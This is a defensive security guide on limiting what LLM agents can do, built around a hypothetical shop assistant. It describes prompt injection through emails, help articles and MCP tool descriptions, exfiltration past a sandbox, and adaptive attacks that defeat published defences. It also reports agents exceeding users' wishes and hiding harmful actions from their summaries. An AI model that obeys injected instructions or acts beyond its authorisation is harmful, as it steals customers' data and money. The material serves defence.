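A published standard can still be rarely used. Darinor believes the developers of most agent systems have never heard of RFC 8693. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), answering a separate NIST request about agent security, sees a gap between the fine-grained results people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

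Respondents to NIST also disagree about how much is new. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, calls agentic AI an evolution rather than a new paradigm and wants NIST to build on its existing standards, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), written for the password-manager company 1Password, divides agent identity into several problems, including identification, enrolment and authentication. Several respondents sell identity products and would benefit if NIST adopted their designs. None of the proposals includes a measurement of how much it reduces theft or misuse, so the case for them rests on reasoning and experience with older software.

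The shop can reasonably start with the older parts, without waiting for any of the emerging standards. It could give the assistant its own account, move the payment key into a broker and have customers sign in before a refund. It can add token exchange once it has an authorization server that supports it.

NIST's guidance is at an early stage. The August post announced a sequel on principles for durable agent identity, which NIST published on 27 October as Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The NCCoE plans a demonstration project and a practice guide documenting working examples from its laboratory. The concept paper limits the first phase to uses inside organisations, such as staff assistants, security analysis and software development. It leaves public-facing agents, such as the shop's support assistant, to possible later phases.

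## Limiting what tools can do

A token can identify the customer whose order is being refunded and the program requesting the refund, but the harm a misused tool can do also depends on what its developers built it to do. OWASP, an online community that publishes free security guidance, calls the general problem excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three usual causes: functions the job doesn't need, permissions the job doesn't need, and high-impact actions that go ahead without an independent check. The definition covers damage from any malfunction of the model, whether it confabulates an order number or obeys a hostile email.

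Excessive agency was sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of the top ten risks for LLM applications. It is third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media. For that edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says the experts' judgement matches the incident data most clearly on this risk.

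### Narrow tools

If a developer gives the support assistant one tool that runs any SQL query on the shop's database, the model can use it to look up an order, but also to read every customer's record, change prices or delete a table. Checking a call to this tool against a policy would require working out what an arbitrary query does. A tool that refunds one order needs only an order number and an amount, and a few lines of code can check both.

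Removing an input from a tool prevents attackers from misusing that input. A shop's refund tool, for example, should have no input for the account that receives the money, because code can always send the refund to the card that paid. An attacker who gets the model to refund someone else's order then gains nothing, although the shop still loses the money.

Reading and writing belong in separate tools with separate permissions. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's mail through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email can make the model search the inbox and forward what it finds. A plugin that can only read mail would prevent this, as would a read-only token or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. The shop's lookup tool already uses a read-only database account, so neither an attack nor a bug can make the tool alter an order.

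No tool should be available by default. To answer "Where is my order?", the application would offer the model the lookup and reply tools but not the refund tool. It must also reject calls to any tool it didn't offer, since the model could output such a call anyway. OWASP warns about tools that developers tried, replaced and forgot to disconnect.

Some actions are easy to reverse if the developers plan for it. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before sending it to the payment service, and mark orders as cancelled instead of deleting them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a folder setting that lets Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, read and write files but not delete them. The agent could still overwrite a file with nonsense, so the user also needs backups. Staff can't recall an email once it has left, but a short delay before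 sending gives them a chance to stop it.

Rate limits reduce the damage from misuse but don't prevent the misuse itself. With a limit of one lookup a minute, the thief who could copy 9,000 records in 15 minutes would get only 15 records. The limit would still allow enough lookups to handle the shop's 500 emails a day. The reply tool needs a limit too, such as one reply for each incoming email.

### A policy check for refunds

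The following check applies four rules to the refund tool. The order must belong to the customer who wrote in, the refund can't exceed the price paid, an employee must approve any refund above $50, and automatic refunds stop at a daily cap of $600. The shop makes 3,000 refunds a year averaging $40, or about $330 a day.

```
refund(order_number, amount):
    customer = the customer who signed in    # set by the application
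    order = find_order(order_number)         # number supplied by the model

    if order is missing:                     refuse
    if order.customer is not customer:       refuse
    if amount <= 0:                          refuse

    total = order.already_refunded + amount
    if total > order.price_paid:             refuse
    if total > 50:                           ask staff
    if refunded_today + amount > 600:        ask staff

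    pay the amount to the card used for the order
    add the amount to both running totals
```

Both "refuse" and "ask staff" end the function, so the payment happens only if a request passes every test.

The check uses a running total for each order because an attacker could otherwise split a $200 refund into four of $50 and avoid approval. Two calls that arrive together could both read the old totals and pass, so the database has to treat the check and the update as one indivisible step. A refund that would exceed the daily cap goes to staff because, if it were refused automatically, an attacker could use up the cap in the morning and leave honest customers without refunds for the rest of the day.

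Suppose the shop has already refunded $280 today. The kettle customer's email leads the model to request a $40 refund on order 7719. Another email, from a customer with his own account, contains hidden instructions that lead the model to request a $480 refund on order 8150, which belongs to someone else.

| Test | Kettle: order 7719, $40 | Injected: order 8150, $480 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order belong to the sender? | Yes | No: refuse |
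| Is the total within the price paid? | Yes, $40 of $40 | Not reached |
| Is the total at most $50? | Yes | Not reached |
| Is the day's total at most $600? | Yes, $320 | Not reached |
| Result | Refund paid | No refund |

The injected request fails even though the attack on the model succeeded completely. But if the attacker names his own order, such as a $45 toaster that he falsely claims arrived broken, his request passes every test. With enough accounts and orders, he could repeat this until the day's automatic refunds reach the cap.

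The check can also let through the model's own mistakes. If the model mistakenly refunded all six of the kettle customer's orders at $40 each, the refunds would pass because they would bring the day's total to only $520. Adding the task limit takes one more line in the check, to compare the order number with the number of the order selected by code for this case. Even then, the model could refund the full $40 when the customer wanted $5 for a chipped lid, because the check enforces a maximum refund but can't determine the right amount.

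### OWASP's risks for agents

The six refunds are an example of tool misuse, a risk in OWASP's separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025). The risk names below follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and the examples apply those risks to the shop.

| Code | Risk | Possible case at the shop |
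|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | A hostile email turns a complaint into a search for other customers' details |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The model requests six permitted refunds instead of one |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | A second agent inherits the assistant's payment key |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A downloaded MCP server changes after the shop approves it |
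| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Text in a spreadsheet leads the model to write and run a harmful script |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | A false refund policy stays in the assistant's memory |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges a product recall from the shop's stock agent |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | The false recall triggers refunds, reorders and emails |
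| ASI09 | Human–agent trust exploitation | A confident summary persuades an employee to approve a false claim |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The assistant drifts from its purpose and changes orders nobody asked about |

The categories overlap, and one hostile email could involve several. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real case for six of the ten, including EchoLeak for ASI01, but none for ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. The shop can use the list to look for gaps in its plans, but the numbers don't measure how often each problem occurs.

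### Sandboxes for code and browsing

A policy check is much less useful when the tool's input is a program. Suppose a café chain emails a spreadsheet of 300 damaged kettles, and the assistant writes and runs a script to add up the prices. The script could also read other files or contact a server. The command that runs it may not reveal this, since, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the file contains.

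The shop should run the script in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The script needs to read one spreadsheet and write its result to one folder, so the sandbox should hide all other files. It should also hide other running programs and stop the script if it uses too much memory or time. The script doesn't need the network.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with an open network connection could send out any secret it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

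The operating system has to enforce these limits because a check inside the application covers only the command that the application runs. If that command starts other programs, the check may miss what they do. But every program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so the operating system can block any attempt. Anthropic built the sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent, on features of Linux and macOS so that the limits also cover any scripts and programs that a command starts.

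A browsing tool needs network access, but the shop could run the browser in a temporary container with no saved passwords, none of the shop's files and no route to its internal systems, and delete the container afterwards. The pages can still contain hostile instructions, so the application should treat their text as untrusted, as it would a stranger's email.

Anthropic tested the value of such limits in February 2026, when one of its researchers tricked an employee into pasting a hostile prompt into Claude Code. The prompt combined ordinary setup steps with instructions to collect the machine's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the theft, because the user had apparently asked for it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have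 stopped it.

Sandboxes have failed too. Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's service. A hostile file contained instructions and an attacker's key for that service, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network check allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own token. In other cases, Claude Code ran commands from a downloaded project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project.

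Anthropic found that the established sandbox software in its products had been dependable, and that the failure in the Cowork leak was in a proxy it had written itself. A small shop should therefore use an existing sandbox and check what it covers. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't restrict the agent's built-in file tools or MCP servers, which run directly on the user's machine. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine isolates those tools and servers too.

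### Approval by a person

OWASP and Google's guide for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, both recommend human approval for high-impact actions. A person can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a photo of a cracked kettle that the shop has never sold. But people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in a later count. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these figures alone don't prove carelessness. For stronger evidence, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rejection rate was about 17%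 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to promote its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Mistakes in the test environment also couldn't damage the testers' own projects. But other studies also suggest that many users don't review requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These answers may well overstate how careful people are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links user review to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files, mostly because the user had turned on automatic approval.

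*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many people might welcome. Without that call, the approval rate was about 32%.

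Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. The participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing the data, recipient or amount in plain language, while the testers had to interpret commands in the middle of a coding task. Either difference could explain the gap, as could the choice of actions, and neither study isolated the cause.

### Fewer prompts and better screens

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. A command that can't leave the sandbox doesn't need a person's permission, and no one has to predict what the agent will do.

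Standing rules are less reliable. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but the group's rate of blocking out-of-task actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided every time. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions it was asked about. Rules can also be too broad. A developer who always allows Python commands has allowed almost anything, because a Python program can start any other program.

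An automated reviewer can approve routine actions and block the rest or pass them to a person. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, the reviewer often identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

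Flagging an out-of-task action doesn't prevent it if the reviewer then approves it. In another of Yan's groups, a model flagged all seven out-of-task actions for human review, and participants approved 46.1% of them.

These results are strong evidence against asking for approval of every action, but approval may still be useful when requests are rare and easy to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste more than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. The shop could get closer to those conditions with its $50 threshold. If a tenth of its 3,000 refunds exceed $50, an employee sees about six requests a week. At two minutes each, these reviews cost $250 a year, compared with $2,500 for reviewing every refund.

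The approval screen should state what will happen, not the command that will cause it. For a $180 refund on a coffee machine, the employee needs to see:

- the item, the price paid and any earlier refunds on the order
- the amount, the card that will receive it and whether the shop can get it back
- the customer's own words and photo, with a label that marks them as the customer's
- the rule that sent the request to staff

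Code should take the first two items directly from the order record. If the screen showed only the model's summary, a hostile email could influence that summary and mislead the employee into approving, a risk OWASP lists as ASI09. The approval must also apply only to this exact order and amount, so any change requires a new decision.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that people should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. An employee who suspects fraud could then close the case to the assistant, so that it can't respond to a rejection by requesting $150 instead. The researchers also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve requests only because they are tired. The shop can measure its employees' attention by occasionally adding a fake request that pays no money and counting how many people reject it.

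### Third-party tools and MCP servers

Suppose a developer connects the shop's assistant to a free MCP server that tracks parcels. The server supplies a name and description for each tool, and the application adds them to the model's input alongside the shop's own tool descriptions. Another stranger wrote the server's descriptions. If that stranger asks for the customer's address and order history along with the tracking number, the model may supply all three.

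Researchers call this kind of harmful description "tool poisoning". *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes instructions written in characters that a human reviewer can't see, and others placed in the descriptions of a tool's individual inputs, where a reviewer may not look. The application may also call the wrong tool if a hostile server offers one with the same name as a legitimate tool, according to *MCPGuard* (2025). An attacker can also present a server as coming from a well-known company. *ETDI* (2025) found no built-in way for MCP clients to verify who made a tool, and proposed that makers sign their tool definitions.

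A server can also be harmless when the shop reviews it and become harmful later, which researchers call a rug pull. In March 2026, *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, noted that clients didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed.

Before using each server, the shop's developer should read its tool descriptions as raw text, with hidden characters made visible, and test it with invented customers. The developer can then replace the supplied description with the shop's own and have code remove every input except the tracking number. The application should connect only to servers on an approved list and identify each tool by both server and name.

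Version pinning means using only the exact version that the shop reviewed. For a server that runs on the shop's own machine, the developer installs that version and turns off automatic updates. For any server, the application can also store a fingerprint of the approved tool definitions, compare it with the current definitions at each connection, and disable any tool whose definition has changed until someone reviews it. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recommends both pinning and sandboxing third-party MCP tools.

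Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so someone at the shop has to watch for updates and review them promptly. Otherwise, the approved version may become the most vulnerable one.

Pinning also protects the shop much less when the server runs on another company's machines, because the operator can start storing or selling the data it receives without changing the description. Anthropic continuously reviews the servers in its directory for this reason, and advises users to treat any others as untrusted.

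Even a legitimate server can pass on hostile text, for example in a delivery note written by a stranger. The parcel server is safest to use when the shop sends it only a tracking number and treats its answers as unverified. If the server returns a false report that a $300 coffee machine never arrived, the refund request still goes to an employee, who can ask the courier for proof of delivery.

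## Recording activity and cutting off access

A refund can pass the policy check and still be wrong. Suppose a customer writes on 14 November that her new toaster arrived without its crumb tray, and asks the shop to send one. The support assistant refunds the full $45 instead, and the policy check allows it. The shop's accountant notices the refund on 30 November. Whether she can find the cause depends on what the application recorded at the time.

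### One record for each tool call

The application's own record of a call to the payment company could contain much more than the company's log, which has little beyond an amount and a card.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time and ticket | 14 November, 11:42; ticket 9031 |
| User | Customer 51877, signed in |
| Application identity | Support assistant, with the versions of its code, model and system prompt |
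| Task | "Missing part", order 8312 |
| Data in the model's text | Email 20988; order 8312; help article 88, version 5; a fingerprint of each |
| Tool and parameters | Refund; order 8312; $45 |
| Policy decision | Allowed: own order, $45 of $45, day's total $310 |
| Result | Paid, with the payment company's reference number |

Ordinary code should write this record, because hostile text can influence anything the model writes, including an explanation of its own refund. The code should save the request before the call and the result afterwards, so that if a crash happens in between, there is still a record that a refund may have been sent. The assistant's account should be able to add records but not change or delete them. To identify the access token, the shop should record the token's number rather than the token itself, because someone reading the log might be able to use the token.

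The accountant uses the payment reference to find ticket 9031. The task was a missing part and the customer's email asks only for a tray, so neither explains a full refund. But the saved text of article 88 includes an instruction, invisible on the formatted page, for the model to refund this toaster in full. The article's edit history shows that an employee pasted in a cleaning tip on 3 November. The tip came from an email sent on 20 October by a stranger, who has since received full refunds on four toasters of his own.

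The article's presence in the text doesn't prove that it caused the refund. A developer can test this by running the ticket on a copy of the assistant 20 times with the article and 20 times without it. If the copy requests a full refund in 17 of the runs with the article and none of the runs without it, the accountant has strong evidence that the article caused the refund.

Many organisations couldn't carry out this investigation. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) reports that the customers his team at Amazon Web Services helps with security incidents often lack logs of the model's inputs and outputs, a history of model versions, and traces of agents' decisions. Nobody can collect these records afterwards. He recommends a reference card that lists each question an investigator might ask, the log that contains the answer, and the query to run.

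### Full records and privacy

The record in the table is short, but the saved text behind it contains customers' emails, addresses and complaints. NIST's profile suggests anonymising data and removing personal details in its actions on content provenance (MS-2.2-002 and MS-2.2-004). Applying that advice strictly to the saved text could destroy evidence. Software that removes names might also alter the hostile passage and, like other redaction, would miss many personal details.

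The stranger's email was 41 days old when the accountant noticed the refund, so a 30-day limit on saved text would have erased it. Saul advises organisations to check that they keep records for at least as long as they typically take to detect a problem.

One compromise is to keep the short records for a year but the full text for only 90 days, which limits the stored text to 45,000 emails. The shop can encrypt the text, require two employees to open it and log each time they do. It can also replace customer numbers in the short records with codes and keep the list that matches them elsewhere. The fingerprints remain after 90 days, and an investigator who finds another copy of a document can use them to confirm that the model read exactly that version, but they can't be used to recover a document if no copy exists.

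Keeping full text only for suspicious tickets would take far less storage, but it would have failed here because nothing about ticket 9031 looked suspicious for 16 days.

Good records can also protect privacy. If the shop knows that article 88 reached the model in 31 tickets, it can check those tickets and contact any affected customers. Without the records, it might have to warn all 200,000 customers.

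### Signals and false alarms

Some warning signs are clear without statistics. Handling a ticket should never return a second customer's record, and a reply should never go to anyone but the identified customer. A single exception to either rule means that a limit has failed. A connection to a new network destination is nearly as clear a sign. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic. The shop would get an occasional false alarm about a new destination, for example when its mail company moves to a new server.

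Lookups per ticket are harder to judge, because honest customers sometimes ask about several orders. The restricted lookup tool can't expose other customers' data, but an unusually high count may still mean that an email is steering the model or that the model is stuck in a loop. Suppose the shop counts lookups over 100 days, during which it handles 50,000 ordinary tickets. Of these, 2% need more than three lookups, 0.2% more than five and 0.01% more than ten. Five hostile emails arrive in the same period and cause 4, 7, 9, 14 and 30 lookups.

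| Alarm above | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lookups | 1,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.5% |
| 5 lookups | 100 | 4 of 5 | 4% |
| 10 lookups | 5 | 2 of 5 | 29% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the lowest threshold would take 83 hours of work to catch one more attack than the middle threshold. An employee who finds nothing in 199 out of 200 alarms will probably stop checking them carefully. The middle threshold produces about one false alarm a day. If each alarm only pauses the ticket and passes it to staff, a false alarm briefly delays the customer. An attacker who guesses the threshold can stay below it, and the toaster refund would not have triggered any of these alarms.

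Once an application limits which calls the model can make, the calls it refuses can help reveal misuse. A single refusal means little, because the model will sometimes get an order number wrong. Five refused calls in an hour from one customer account, all for other people's orders, would justify suspending that account's access to the assistant.

These thresholds are examples, and the shop has to set its own from its own tickets. There is little official advice on the subject. In a review based on three workshops and a literature search, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after launch, including incident monitoring. The shop should also test its alarms, for instance by submitting a harmless ticket each month that needs 12 lookups.

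### Decoys

A decoy is a record or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so almost any use of it is suspicious. The shop could add invented customers to its database, each with an email address that the shop controls. If the assistant retrieves one of these records, the row-level rule has failed. If an advertisement arrives at one of the addresses, somebody has probably copied the customer list, perhaps from a supplier whose logs the shop can't see.

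If a thief copies a random fraction *f* of the records, the chance that the copy includes at least one of *d* decoys is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵈ. A thief who takes 9,000 of 200,000 records has a 60% chance of copying at least one decoy if there are 20, and a 99% chance if there are 100. A thief who takes only 100 records has about a 1% chance of copying one of 20, so decoys are much better at revealing bulk theft than at revealing the leak of a single address.

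A decoy credential works in a similar way. A developer leaves a false payment key in an old configuration file, and the service that receives the key denies access and raises an alarm. An alarm means that someone has read the file and tried the key, so the shop should assume that they also have everything else that was in the file.

Backup programs and mass mailings will also access decoy customer records, so staff need a private list of the decoys. Larger organisations sometimes build whole decoy systems, called honeypots. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists the honeypot as one of the roles AI can play in an incident, in which it uses deception on the defender's behalf.

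### What to do when misuse is suspected

On 30 November the accountant doesn't yet know about article 88. She has found nine unexplained toaster refunds, and someone may have stolen the payment key. Switching off the model wouldn't stop a thief, because stolen keys and refresh tokens work whether or not the model is running. Refunds already waiting out their one-hour delay would still go through, and the nightly job would still retry failed ones.

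A better order puts the credentials first.

1. **Revoke credentials.** The shop cancels the payment key in the broker, the assistant's other keys and all its refresh tokens. Access tokens that services can't cancel expire within 15 minutes. Staff can still issue urgent refunds by hand.
2. **Disable the tools that change anything.** These include refunds, replies and writing to memory. Someone also has to hold the queued refunds and pause the nightly job.
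3. **Preserve the records.** Staff suspend automatic deletion, then copy the logs, saved text, memory, search index and every version of the articles. Cleaning first would destroy the evidence.
4. **Find the affected data.** Once the investigation reaches article 88, a search for version 5 produces 31 tickets. Staff read all 31 replies as well as the nine refunds, and check what each revoked credential had accessed.
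5. **Clean memory and indexes.** The shop restores the earlier article, rebuilds the search index and removes cached answers, memories and case summaries that came from the 31 tickets. Otherwise a summary could bring the false refund rule back.
6. **Notify.** The shop contacts affected customers, the payment company and any supplier involved. A lawyer should hear much earlier, because legal deadlines may already be running. EU data protection law generally allows 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach.
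7. **Restore in stages.** With new credentials, the assistant first drafts replies for staff to send, then sends its own, and gets refunds back last. Before each stage, a developer runs the hostile article against a copy.

The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists collecting evidence before shutdown, and it recommends verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The shop can stop the losses first because its records are already on a separate system. An organisation that starts collecting evidence only after an alarm has a harder choice, because shutting down a machine may erase its memory.

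Cutting off access can also do damage. Saul has seen customers improvise containment, and in some cases this did more harm than the attacker, such as when killing an agent corrupted data that other systems relied on. If the shop stops the assistant after a refund but before the order record changes, the nightly job might pay the customer twice. Saul also finds that keys, tokens and service accounts created for AI systems are often missing from responders' inventories, so nobody knows what revoking them will break. He recommends a tested revocation procedure for each credential that names an owner and states how losing the credential would affect the business.

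### Plans, reports and the gaps NIST found

Several actions in NIST's profile cover preparation for such an incident. Under MG-2.3-001, the response plan covers the suppliers behind the system and includes contact details and a format for notifying those who depend on the system. GV-6.2-003 covers plans for third-party AI, including who is responsible for the response, regular rehearsals and a check against breach-reporting laws. At the shop, a rehearsal could measure the minutes between an alarm and the payment service refusing a test refund.

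GV-4.3-002 covers the minimum contents of an incident report, such as a title, the reporter, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. The shop should add which credentials were exposed and where the evidence is. ISO/IEC 25870, an international project on data elements for AI incident reports, has compared existing schemes from security, medicine and consumer products, according to workshop slides published by NIST. GV-1.5-002 calls for a review after each incident, in which the shop would look into why nobody had read the pasted tip as plain text.

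Outsiders also need a way to report problems, as the joint guidance recommends. The shop shouldn't rely on its support mailbox for this, because the assistant would read the complaints about itself.

The classification of AI incidents is still unsettled. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separating attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, from harm through misuse or malfunction. The joint guidance covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so a large enough run of mistaken refunds could qualify, but the toaster refunds would not. The accountant can't tell on the first day which kind of incident she has, so the shop should start with the same seven steps in either case.

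Raunak and Cihon opened a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 that drew more than 400 participants. NIST published the participants' experience and opinions on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), the bulletin announcing the report, lists work still to do on monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibility among model developers, deployers and users. NIST also intends to update SP 800-61, its general incident response guideline, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026) believes that few organisations have revised their response plans for AI, though he gives no count.

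A small shop can base its plan on the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies that draws on NIST's framework and SP 800-61. The template runs from preparation through containment and recovery to a review. The shop still has to adapt it to its own suppliers. For example, its contract with the model provider should require the provider to confirm during an incident which version of the model was running, and should name the person who will do so.

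## What controlled tests show about attacks and defences

Most of the limits described so far come from reasoning about how LLM applications work. Researchers measure how well these and other defences work by building a simulated workplace, giving an agent an ordinary task there, and planting an attack in something the agent will read.

### How a test works

The shop's red team could run such a test on its copy of the support assistant. The legitimate task might be to answer the email about the cracked kettle. The tester also chooses an injected goal, such as sending another customer's address to a stranger, and hides text in a delivery note to make the assistant pursue it. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated services to see whether the kettle customer got her refund and whether the outgoing mail contains the other customer's address.

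Many such runs measure the share of tasks completed and the attack success rate. Both matter, because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this method into a shared test, which most of the studies below use or build on. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. The researchers paired each of 97 tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 cases. The bank, for instance, has 16 tasks and nine goals, which make 144 cases. The researchers used code to check whether an attack succeeded, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

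The first results are now mainly of historical interest. Every model completed less than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. An attack that addressed GPT-4o and its user by name succeeded in 47.7% of cases, and using the wrong model's name roughly halved that rate. In one simple defence, the model chose the tools it needed before it read any outside data, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The support assistant has this problem because it needs the reply tool to answer customers, and an attacker needs the same tool to leak an address.

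Later researchers have expanded AgentDojo and built similar but harder tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of task and attack. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks in settings such as shopping, and some of its outside text contains helpful instructions. For example, a courier's email might explain how to book a collection. A defence that made the agent ignore every instruction in an email would stop attacks but would also make the agent fail this task.

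### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) demonstrated this in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agents it tested ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks best. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular application.

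CAISI also tried five injected goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for repeated attempts. Success varied widely between goals. Attackers often made the agent run a malicious program, but rarely made it steal and delete a user's files. The file theft could still be the greater danger because it would do so much harm.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In their automated attacks, a program tried some wording on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. The table gives results for some of the defences against prompt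 injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
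| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had allowed as few as 1% to succeed, and Meta SecAlign 2%.

These tests were severe because the researchers did not limit the attackers' computing power, and the program attacking the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. A stranger emailing the shop would have neither advantage. However, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, a program that had a small budget and learned only whether each attack had worked. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the program's attacks succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Five defences had kept the success rate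 of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent, which restricts tool calls, did the same against the adapted attacks.

Detectors can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider them easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well send most of the hostile email a small shop receives. But the shop cannot rely on a detector to stop someone who keeps revising an attack.

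Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the text called for. "Deal with this email" is one such request, while "find the delivery date of order 7719" specifies both the action and the order. The result supports having the support assistant choose from a fixed list of case types.

### Public competitions

Competitions with prize money can test models against more inventive attacks than a few researchers could devise. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 succeeded, and participants got every model to produce every behaviour that the organisers had set as a target.

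Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The gap was widest when the attacker's goal was a forbidden action, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. A shop that tests its assistant only by typing hostile messages into a chat box could therefore badly underestimate the danger from delivery notes and forwarded email.

The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. The models broke the rules on 20–60% of the target behaviours with a single attack for each, and most models did so on nearly all of them with ten. These rates are high partly because the organisers had selected attacks that worked.

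In a later competition, attackers had the harder goal of making the agent do something harmful and, usually, keeping its final answer from revealing it. For example, an agent checking a user's email might mark an urgent contract as read and leave it out of the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

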